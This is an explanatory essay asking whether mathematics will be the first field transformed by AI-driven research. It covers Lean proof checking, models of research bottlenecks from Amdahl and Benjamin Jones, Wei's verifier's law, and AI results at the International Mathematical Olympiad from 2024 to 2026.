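# Mathematics as the first field to be transformed by automated research

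## The question, and what a machine-checked proof is

Automated research is research in which AI systems do work that once required trained people, such as posing questions, trying to answer them and testing the answers. Many people expected mathematics to be the first field it would change, because mathematicians need no laboratory and have had proof assistants, programs that check a proof one inference at a time, for about forty years. There is now evidence for that expectation. On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture open since 1859, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, and a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude.

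The question is whether mathematics changes before other fields once AI systems can do research, and whether it does so because no physical experiment slows it down. Mathematics might change first for another reason, such as AI companies choosing it as a training ground. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organization that develops the proof assistant Lean, noted in a 2025 essay for Asterisk that the start-up Harmonic had raised $75 million on the prospect that practice in mathematics would make models reason better elsewhere. If money and attention explain why mathematics changes first, the lack of physical experiments explains less than it seems to.

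### Three claims that travel together

One claim is that mathematics has the fewest physical bottlenecks, meaning physical steps that faster thinking does not shorten, such as growing cells or running a trial. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the lab. This is what we would expect if physical bottlenecks matter, but it is only indirect evidence about mathematics.

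Another claim is that mathematical results are the easiest to check. Marblestone argues that a theorem may have many proofs, but each is either right or wrong, and a computer can tell which. This is true of proofs written in a formal language, but not of proofs as mathematicians normally write them. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and would say only that they were "99%" certain of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. For a computer to check a proof, somebody has to write it in the formal language.

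The remaining claim is the historical one that AI will transform mathematics first, or already has. It needs a comparison with other fields, and neither of the other claims implies it. Philosophy also needs no laboratories, but it has no mechanical test for its arguments. A new compound may take months to make even if measuring it takes only an afternoon. A field could have both advantages and still not be first if another field, such as programming, was transformed earlier.

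People still treat one claim as if it implied the next. An essay in Boston Review parodies this reasoning with a syllogism: AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. The syllogism leaves out what would count as winning in mathematics. Passing the checker is a good test of whether a given statement has been proved, but there is no comparable test for deciding which statements deserve a proof.

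### What "transformed" could mean

The simplest meaning of "transformed" is that mathematics produces more theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts in 372 families of results, according to The Indian Express, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. By that measure, the release goes a long way towards transforming mathematics, provided the results hold up and other mathematicians have some use for them.

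Proving more theorems doesn't necessarily mean solving problems faster, since a field can produce hundreds of easy results while its hard problems take as long as ever. A fair measure of speed would run from the day someone poses a problem to the day other mathematicians accept the answer. Timing only the search for the proof overstates how much the machine speeds up the work.

"Transformed" could also mean that mathematicians come to do different work. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* calls the arrival of AI in mathematics a "seismic shift in what it means to do math". The article was prompted by an AI system's verification of sphere-packing proofs for which Maryna Viazovska had already won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The verification produced no new theorem, so if it was a transformation, it was one of working habits.

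These meanings can conflict. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the geometer Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On that view, ten thousand correct proofs that nobody understands would barely advance the subject, but would do a lot of damage to a profession that awards jobs for proving theorems. Bessis's subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", depends on this distinction between theorems and understanding. At a Royal Society meeting described in Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, the number theorist Ben Green said he saw the potential for a golden age and also a threat to much of what mathematicians value, and he could well be right about both.

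Anyone who says that AI has transformed mathematics should therefore say which meaning they intend and what would count against it. For a claim about theorems, the evidence is the number of open problems with proofs that hold up under scrutiny. For a claim about speed, it is the total elapsed time, including waiting. For a claim about the work itself, it is how mathematicians spend their weeks and what journals and hiring committees reward.

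### The stages of mathematical research

Mathematical research roughly consists of choosing a question, conjecturing an answer, proving it, checking the proof, explaining it and absorbing it into the field. One theorem from 2023 went through most of these steps in public, and Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes them in detail.

Ten numbers chosen at random can give as many as 45 different sums when every pair is added. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 17, because many pairs have the same sum (1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are all 7). Katalin Marton conjectured that a set with few different sums must have a strong pattern in it. Terence Tao, Ben Green and Timothy Gowers made some progress on a refined version in the early 2000s and then got stuck. In 2023 Tao and Green went back to it with Freddie Manners, who had been developing techniques from probability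 theory that looked promising. Their choice of question depended on a judgement that an old problem had become tractable. Gowers rejoined them, and the four posted a proof on 9 November.

Four days later Tao invited volunteers to help him check the proof by putting it into Lean. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, drew up a plan in 13 sections, and Tao cut the argument into lemmas (small intermediate results) of about five lines each, so that people could claim one and work on it alone. By 28 November he had more volunteers than tasks. The volunteers also had to add some basic probability theory that Lean's library lacked.

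Explaining and absorbing a result are harder to date. They include lectures, simpler second proofs, and other people gradually starting to use the result without thinking about it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, allows time for this. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute considers an award only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and the solution is generally accepted.

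None of these stages involves growing or building anything, so the claim about physical bottlenecks looks sound. But explanation and absorption still go at the pace of human readers, and even a prover (an AI system that searches for proofs) that works a hundred times faster would not speed them up. Work at one stage also informs the others. In an October lecture reported by The Indian Express, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate but are not the destination. If he is right, failed attempts at a proof help mathematicians choose the next question, and a machine that goes straight to the answer may give them less to work with.

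### Statement, proof, axioms, kernel, library

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking involves too many steps to do by hand, so it is done with software called a proof assistant. Several exist, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

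A Lean user writes a statement and its proof as separate objects. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's library, although nobody could prove the hypothesis.

Axioms are statements that a proof may assume without argument. Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "real number". Bertrand Russell devised this approach after he found in 1901 that allowing any description to define a set leads to contradiction. His example was the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and in type theory the expression "a set that contains itself" is a grammatical error. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead, and Hales points them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate each system into the other, with some extra assumptions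 about very large infinite sets. Lean adds three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, and can list the axioms that any given theorem depends on.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks the inferences. Tens of thousands of lines of other code expand a user's shorthand into full detail. The university lecture *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that bugs in this outer code are harmless as long as the kernel checks its output. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who need not understand the business to see whether the accounts add up. The kernel can have bugs too, so the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running several independently written checkers on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

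Lean's library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. Without it, every proof would have to start from the axioms. Hartnett also describes how Tao relied on Mathlib in his first Lean project. He could assert on paper that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but in Lean he had to find the lemma in Mathlib that justified it. He also had to specify each time whether "3" meant the natural number, the integer or the real number, and his code kept failing because he forgot.

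### A theorem in six lines

The usual first exercise is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose the proof is short. If *m* and *n* are even, there are whole numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. Then *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number. Here is the same argument in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
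    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The word `theorem` introduces a result, and `sum_of_evens` is the name later proofs can use to cite it. In `(m n : Nat)` the colon means "of type", so *m* and *n* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The symbol `∃` means "there exists", so `∃ a, m = 2 * a` means that *m* is even. The label `hm` in front of it names that assumption. The colon after `hm` also means "of type", because a statement is a type and its proofs are the things of that type. The course notes *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27* give two equivalent readings of a line such as `hP : P`, that P is true and that hP is a proof of P.

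The colon after the last bracket separates the assumptions from the conclusion, `∃ c, m + n = 2 * c`. Everything up to this point is the statement. The sign `:=` introduces the proof, and `by` opens a list of instructions called tactics.

The assumption `hm` is that a suitable number exists. The first `obtain` line names this number `a` and names the fact that *m* = 2*a* `ha`. The next line does the same for *n*. The conclusion also asserts that a number exists, so the `exact` line supplies one, giving in angle brackets the number *a* + *b* and a proof that it works. That inner proof uses `rw`, short for "rewrite", to replace *m* by 2*a* and *n* by 2*b*, which leaves 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) to show. `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law from Lean's own basic library, multiplies out the right-hand side. The two sides are now identical and the proof is finished.

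The tactics are instructions for building one long expression, the proof term, and the kernel checks only that expression. Here the proof term is a function that takes two numbers *m* and *n*, with a proof that each is even, and returns a number *c* with a proof that *m* + *n* = 2*c*. The kernel works out the type of this expression and compares it with the statement. Along the way it confirms that *a* + *b* is a natural number, that each replacement uses an equation of the right form, and that the distributive law, which it checked when that law entered the library, yields 2(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* + 2*b*. If the proof had `a * b` in place of `a + b`, the distributive law would not apply, and Lean would stop with an error before there was a finished term to check.

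The theorem's name has no effect on the check. If someone replaces every 2 with a 3, the proof still passes, as a correct theorem about multiples of three that is still named `sum_of_evens`. People have to judge whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, and this is hard when the statement is long.

### Proving, translating, and the systems that do both

Informal proving means finding an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, as Tao and his three co-authors did for Marton's conjecture. Formal proving means finding one directly in a language like Lean. Formalization translates an existing prose proof or statement into such a language, and autoformalization is formalization done by an AI system. News reports often confuse these. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the model was following a simplified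 version of the proof Andrew Wiles found in the 1990s, as The Indian Express notes. The translation was impressive and shows that checking proofs now takes much less effort, but it did not add a new theorem to those already known.

Most of these AI systems are built around a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using a huge body of text until the program is good at predicting what comes next. The model writes an answer by making such predictions one after another, and this procedure doesn't guarantee that a fluent proof is correct.

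Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program makes many attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In Go, the rules of the game determine who won. Marblestone argues that a proof checker provides the same kind of score for mathematics, without paying a person to judge each attempt.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It might write Lean code, run the checker, read the error message and try again. A group of agents can split up a problem much as Tao's volunteers did, with each taking one lemma, and the checker ensures that the pieces fit. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's agents, with occasional high-level guidance from people, proved roughly 30,300 theorems over eleven days and used about 29,500 of them in the final version.

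## The theoretical case for mathematics going first

The case rests on three premises. Mathematical research has few steps that must wait for physical processes, machines can check its results exactly and with little computation, and its experiments cost next to nothing. All three are roughly true, but there is an objection to each that changes what we should expect.

### Few physical steps

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same arithmetic works for a research project. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds it up. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the accelerated share now takes *p*/*s*. So:

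speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The figures below are invented, and show how the formula behaves when AI does its share a hundred times faster (*s* = 100).

| Imaginary field | *p* | Speed-up | A 100-week project now takes | Speed-up with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.95 | about 17 times | 5.95 weeks | 20 times |
| A laboratory science | 0.4 | about 1.7 times | 60.4 weeks | about 1.7 times |
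| A field that depends on long trials | 0.1 | about 1.1 times | 90.1 weeks | about 1.1 times |

The AI is equally good in all three rows, but the speed-up in mathematics is ten times that in the laboratory science. Even so, five of the 5.95 weeks that remain in the mathematical project go to steps the AI does not speed up. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than one week, while halving the time those steps take would save two and a half.

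Nobody knows what *p* is for real mathematics, and it depends on which time we measure. A value of 0.95 may not be far off for a mathematician's working hours, but it is probably much too high for calendar time. Referees spent four years on the Kepler conjecture, so even if Hales and Ferguson had found their proof in an afternoon, other mathematicians would have waited four years for a verdict. That wasn't a physical bottleneck, since nothing had to grow or be built, but it still counts in Amdahl's formula.

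Amdahl held the size of the job fixed. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers usually take on bigger jobs, and asked how much more they could do in the same time. With *p* = 0.95 and *s* = 100, the answer is 0.05 + 0.95 × 100, or about 95 times as much. This more optimistic result carries over to mathematics only if the human 5% does not grow with the output. That might be true of choosing a research programme, which a person can do once for a thousand theorems, but not of reading proofs, since 95 times as many proofs take 95 times as long to read. So AI could increase the number of theorems far more than it shortens the wait for any particular one.

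### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's argument, in which the slow steps are "weak links". Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large collection of tasks and makes the rate of progress proportional to a kind of average of the output at each:

progress ∝ [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here *r*(*j*) is the output at task *j*, and θ sets how badly a weak task holds back the others. If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and gains at one task could raise the total without limit. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and low values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

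Jones cites an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. This is decent evidence that research has weak links, but the estimates come from differences between people, so applying them to machines is an assumption.

With θ = −1, the model limits how much intelligence can speed up research. If a third of a research budget goes on machines, materials and buildings, and the rest on people, then making everything in that third infinitely productive would make research go 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of what is in that third, because the rest is particle accelerators and electricity, research would go at most 1.44 times faster. Automating the tasks people do makes much more difference. Jones supposes that machines already do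 half of all research tasks. If infinitely capable AI then took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could go at most 4 times faster, and if it took over 90% of them, at most 225 times faster.

These ceilings are higher than Amdahl's. If a third of the work becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5, while Jones's model gives the square of that, 2.25. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory takes the third of its budget that it used to spend on the tasks AI has made free and spends it on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up as well. Much depends on whether mathematics can do the same. A journal could use the savings from automated proof search to pay referees, but only a handful of people may be able to read a given proof, and paying them more won't make them read it ten times faster.

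Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples of fields where thinking is nearly all of the work and where superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. He contrasts these with drug development and particle physics, which need many experiments. But he also suggests a quick test for strong bottlenecks, by asking whether failure at one critical task ruins the whole result. Proofs are a very clear case, because one false lemma can invalidate a proof with 200 otherwise correct pages. Mathematics therefore seems to have few tasks that AI cannot do in principle, but doing any of them badly can ruin the result.

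Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if machines take over every task in producing ideas, growth can become explosive, because it is no longer limited by scarce human input. They also list ways this could fail. An essential task may resist automation, or physics may limit how far an essential input can be improved, as with power stations, whose efficiency has a theoretical maximum. Good ideas may also run out, which economists call "fishing out". AI might improve the search for ideas, but it would not change which ideas there are to find. Fishing out is the limit that applies most directly to mathematics. If the theorems within reach of current methods are proved quickly and the rest are much harder, a burst of results could be followed by a slowdown, even without any laboratory work to cause delays.

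Charles Jones, who co-wrote that paper, has since put more weight on the human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices (a standard calculation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for the same pattern in American economic history. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated and when, so the exact figure deserves little trust. If the pattern holds for research, though, a better prover matters less than a system that can also do the next stage.

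Critics of these models mostly accept the logic and dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects the remaining tasks to be automated sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Mathematics is a good place to look for early signs of who is right, since its remaining tasks don't involve robots or factories.

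### Cheap and exact checking

One use of a kernel's verdict is as a filter, which makes a prover useful even if it is nearly always wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prover's attempts at a lemma are correct once in a thousand tries. Five thousand independent attempts would then contain at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. A person who spent an hour on each attempt would need about two and a half working years to check them all, whereas the kernel can check them without anyone reading them.

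The other use is as the score in reinforcement learning, which is how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, points out that both uses are searches. Filtering is a search for a solution that passes the check, and training is a search for a model whose solutions tend to pass.

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His "verifier's law" also holds that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as better or worse.

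Formal proof does very well on the first three. It does well on the fourth only if "quality" means correctness rather than interest, because a kernel accepts a pointless theorem as readily as a deep one. It fails the fifth, since the kernel returns only yes or no. Wei replies that averaging these results over many examples gives a smoother score. This works when a prover succeeds some of the time, but on a hard open problem where every attempt fails, the average is zero and the prover has nothing to learn from. Something else then has to supply the intermediate steps, for example by breaking the problem into lemmas the prover can manage.

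As a law, Wei's claim is weaker than it sounds. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks which are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so researchers have hardly tested the half of his claim about tasks that are hard to verify. The claim is also hard to disprove, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If an easily checked problem stays unsolved for fifty years, a defender can say that it wasn't solvable, or that AI hasn't got to it yet.

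Still, checking AI's results is harder in fields that have no kernel. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, reports that it has become a bottleneck in his team's projects, partly because AI makes new kinds of errors, in unexpected places. MIT Sloan describes research that predicts the same bottleneck across the economy, as output surges, people who can verify it become scarce, and AI takes over the junior work in which people used to learn to verify it. Mathematics will probably suffer less from this, at least for proofs that are already in Lean.

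Most mathematics isn't in Lean. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, noted that only millions of lines of Lean code existed, whereas reliable language models typically need billions to learn from. This shortage may ease as AI systems write more Lean, although machine-written proofs may not be as good to learn from as the ones in Mathlib.

Mathematics also has easy checks other than Lean. Wei mentions that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem instantly, which requires no proof assistant. A model could become good at mathematics by practising on problems with known answers, and then write its proofs in prose for people to read. Exact checking in some form would then explain why AI is good at mathematics, but formal checking in particular would explain much less.

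### Cheap experiments

Mathematicians experiment more than their published papers suggest. They work out examples, look for a pattern, guess a rule and try to disprove it. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold called mathematics a branch of physics in which the experiments are cheap. As a teenager, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed how quickly primes thin out as numbers get larger. Other mathematicians proved his guess correct in 1896.

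In a 2026 *Nature* comment, *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues identify this as the main difference between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Prototype "AI scientists" in experimental fields still have to mix reagents, grow cells and deal with noisy data. In mathematics and theoretical physics, they argue, experiments are fast and digital, and the data are clean and plentiful. A table of prime numbers, for example, contains no measurement error. In 2022, researchers including He used AI to analyse large collections of elliptic curves, which are central to number theory. When they plotted the results, they found wave-like bands that reminded them of flocks of starlings. They needed no new apparatus to find the pattern, which nobody had predicted.

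A system can also learn from experiments that are easy to run if the results can be scored. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions, scores them, and modifies the best ones. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side 1, where the score is the size of the outer hexagon. This problem meets all five of his conditions, including the one that formal proof fails. When experts tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on them in several cases. Much of mathematics has no such score to improve, and Yang-Hui He cautions that the 67 problems were of a kind that suits this search, such as finding bounds and counterexamples.

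Experiments also cannot settle most mathematical questions. Billions of successes without a failure would be enough to establish a law in physics, but a mathematical claim with the same record is still only a conjecture. For example, a refined version of Gauss's formula slightly overestimates the number of primes in every case that anyone has computed, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it sometimes underestimates them, at numbers far too large for any table to include.

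Experiments that are easy to run also produce many conjectures. Burtsev and colleagues acknowledge that most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that experts still decide which to pursue. They wrote in June 2026 that AI systems lacked "taste", a sense of where a question comes from and why it is timely, and that no AI had yet invented a radically new concept. Their institute works on AI for mathematics and one of them works at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious motive to play down what AI can do. If they are right, easier experiments shift the work from producing conjectures to sorting them, and there is no automatic check for sorting as a proof assistant's kernel provides for proofs.

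### Limits on the returns to intelligence

One can also ask what mathematics would still lack if intelligence were unlimited. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way how much a given task would gain from more intelligence. He lists five things that might limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from people and institutions, and the laws of physics.

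Most of these constrain mathematics only lightly. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experimental data or for permission to run clinical trials. Particle physicists, by contrast, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intrinsic complexity does have a counterpart in mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. No prover can settle those statements without new axioms, but most of the questions that mathematicians work on are probably not of this kind.

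The speed of the outside world is relevant to mathematics because Amodei includes in it anything that involves communicating with people, as well as cells and animals. In mathematics, this covers refereeing, teaching and persuading colleagues that a new definition is the right one.

Amodei's essay also contains an argument against mathematics going first, although he doesn't present it as one. He thinks that much of the progress in biology comes from a few inventions, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that more talented researchers could make such inventions ten times as frequent. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of ideas caused that delay, then biology has a higher *p* than its months of cell culture suggest. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion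 *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That doubt is reasonable, but finding a way round a bottleneck would still take time, and mathematics would be ahead until then.

The laws of physics also constrain automated mathematics. Provers run on chips, and Amodei notes that there are limits to how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use. Long before anyone reaches those limits, people have to build the chips, data centres and power stations. Computing power is therefore a physical constraint on mathematics, even though mathematicians don't have to handle the hardware. Experiments that need little computation can also come to need a lot, because in many problems each additional object doubles the number of cases to check.

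Benjamin Jones's model can include this through a simple rule that researchers use a machine for a task only if it gets more done per dollar than a person would. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a young mathematician costs $2,000 a week and takes a week to prove a certain kind of lemma. A prover that does it in an hour for $10,000 is 40 times faster in working hours but costs five times as much, so it isn't worth buying unless someone is in a hurry or wants the publicity. Mathematicians are cheap compared with other researchers because they don't need laboratories, so a machine has to be cheaper to replace them. An AI company may pay anyway to show off its model, and then the first famous results will be poor evidence of what most mathematicians can afford.

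### Fields that might change sooner

Software is the most serious rival to mathematics. It needs no laboratory, programmers can run tests automatically, models have far more ordinary code than Lean code to learn from, and there are customers for the results. Wei points out that a team may need years to build a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. Tests are a weaker check than a proof assistant's kernel, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on a case that nobody thought of. But unlike a proof, a program is often useful even if it occasionally fails, so software might well change first. One can reply that most programming isn't research, but that narrows the claim to mathematics being the first science to be transformed.

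Theoretical computer science is hard to separate from mathematics. Its results are theorems, and the same proof-assistant kernel can check them. Some of its results are also algorithms, which people can run and time, and this gives it a further advantage. AlphaEvolve's improved methods for multiplying matrices count as progress in both fields. If theoretical computer science changed a year earlier than number theory, that would barely count against the prediction that mathematics goes first.

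AI research has digital experiments and numerical scores, and the companies that build the models have a strong incentive to automate it. But its experiments can require a lot of computing power. A mathematician can test many conjectures on a laptop, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may mean training one, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but can't make each one finish sooner without more or better hardware. AI research could also speed itself up, since better AI would do better AI research. Amodei expects some of this, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually become the main limits. Aghion and colleagues add that self-improvement could also slow because of fishing out, where new ideas become harder to find.

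Burtsev and colleagues group theoretical physics with mathematics, which seems right for producing ideas, but ideas in physics are harder to check. Physicists rely on tools that nobody has defined rigorously, such as Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes a quantum system by adding up every way something could happen. A kernel can't check an argument whose terms have no formal definition. Even when a derivation is flawless, it takes an experiment to show whether nature behaves that way.

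Philosophy has the fewest physical steps of all, but it has almost none of the other features on the list. It fails the first of Wei's conditions because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a good solution. If not needing a laboratory were enough for AI to change a field early, philosophy should change about as early as mathematics. If mathematics changes much sooner, the difference must come from how easily its results can be checked, or from the money that this attracts.

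### Three predictions

**Mathematics leads other fields.** AI should settle open problems, and shorten the time it takes to settle them, in mathematics before it does so in other sciences. This prediction is more likely to hold against the laboratory sciences than against software and AI research, though it would still be interesting if it held only against the laboratory sciences. If programmers' work changed earlier and more deeply than mathematicians' work, the general prediction fails, even if AI settles famous conjectures.

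**Formal checking makes the lead possible.** If so, provers that train against a kernel, or filter their output through one, should do clearly better than provers that work only in prose. AI should also get further in the areas of mathematics that Mathlib covers well. Evidence against this would be a series of important results that AI systems found in prose and human referees confirmed, and that were formalized in Lean only afterwards or not at all. Lean would then, at most, have helped people trust the results, not find them.

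**The remaining delay shifts to the work people do.** As the search for proofs gets faster, a growing share of the time between posing a problem and accepting its answer should be taken up by choosing the problem, checking that the formal statement means what it should, reading the proof and explaining it. This prediction fails if those stages speed up as much as the search does, perhaps because AI takes them over too. It also fails if the longest wait is for computing power, which would give mathematics a physical bottleneck after all.

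## Olympiad results and how the provers behind them work

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has become the best-known public test of AI in mathematics. Each country sends up to six students, who get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), and none needs university mathematics. Graders award up to 7 points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns very little. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest.

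Olympiad problems are new each year, so a model that finished training before the contest can't have read the solutions. People outside the AI companies can also mark its proofs by the rules they use for students. Medals are a less steady measure because the cutoff changes. A gold medal required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. With only six problems, one lucky or unlucky problem also changes the score a lot.

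### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Year | System | Result | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 points, silver standard | Two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 points, gold standard | IMO graders |
| 2025 | An experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 points, gold standard | Three former IMO medallists |
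| 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Four problems on time, a fifth late | Proof-checking software |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | Five problems | Proof-checking software |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 points | IMO graders, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 points, according to the company | A process separate from the student contest |
| 2026 | A system built on Nemotron models (Nvidia) | 30 points, gold standard | IMO graders |

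At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems had more help and more time than the students. People first translated the problems into formal language, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for the others. Timothy Gowers, one of Tao's co-authors on Marton's conjecture, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave full marks to all four proofs, including one for Problem 6, which only five of the 609 students solved. The systems failed on both combinatorics problems and finished one point short of gold.

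The 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary language, without anyone translating them, and wrote their proofs in prose (heise online, *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*). Both companies said they had kept to the students' time limit. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Only Google's result was official. OpenAI had not entered, and three outside medallists marked its proofs (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that graders found Google's solutions clear and mostly easy to follow (quoted in Popular Science, *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*).

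The two companies also quarrelled over timing. GDN Online reported that the IMO had asked the companies working with it to wait until 28 July to publish, but OpenAI published on 19 July and said a board member had given it permission. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) took the hurry as a sign of how fierce the race had become. The hurry also fits the suspicion that AI companies work on mathematics partly for the publicity.

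Two other systems worked in Lean that summer, one from Harmonic (*Aristotle*, 2025) and one from ByteDance (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). People wrote the formal statements for both, as they had for AlphaProof. ByteDance, which took part at the IMO's invitation, had four complete proofs by the deadline, worth 28 points, and finished the fifth afterwards. Harmonic's report credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which overstates its result at the deadline.

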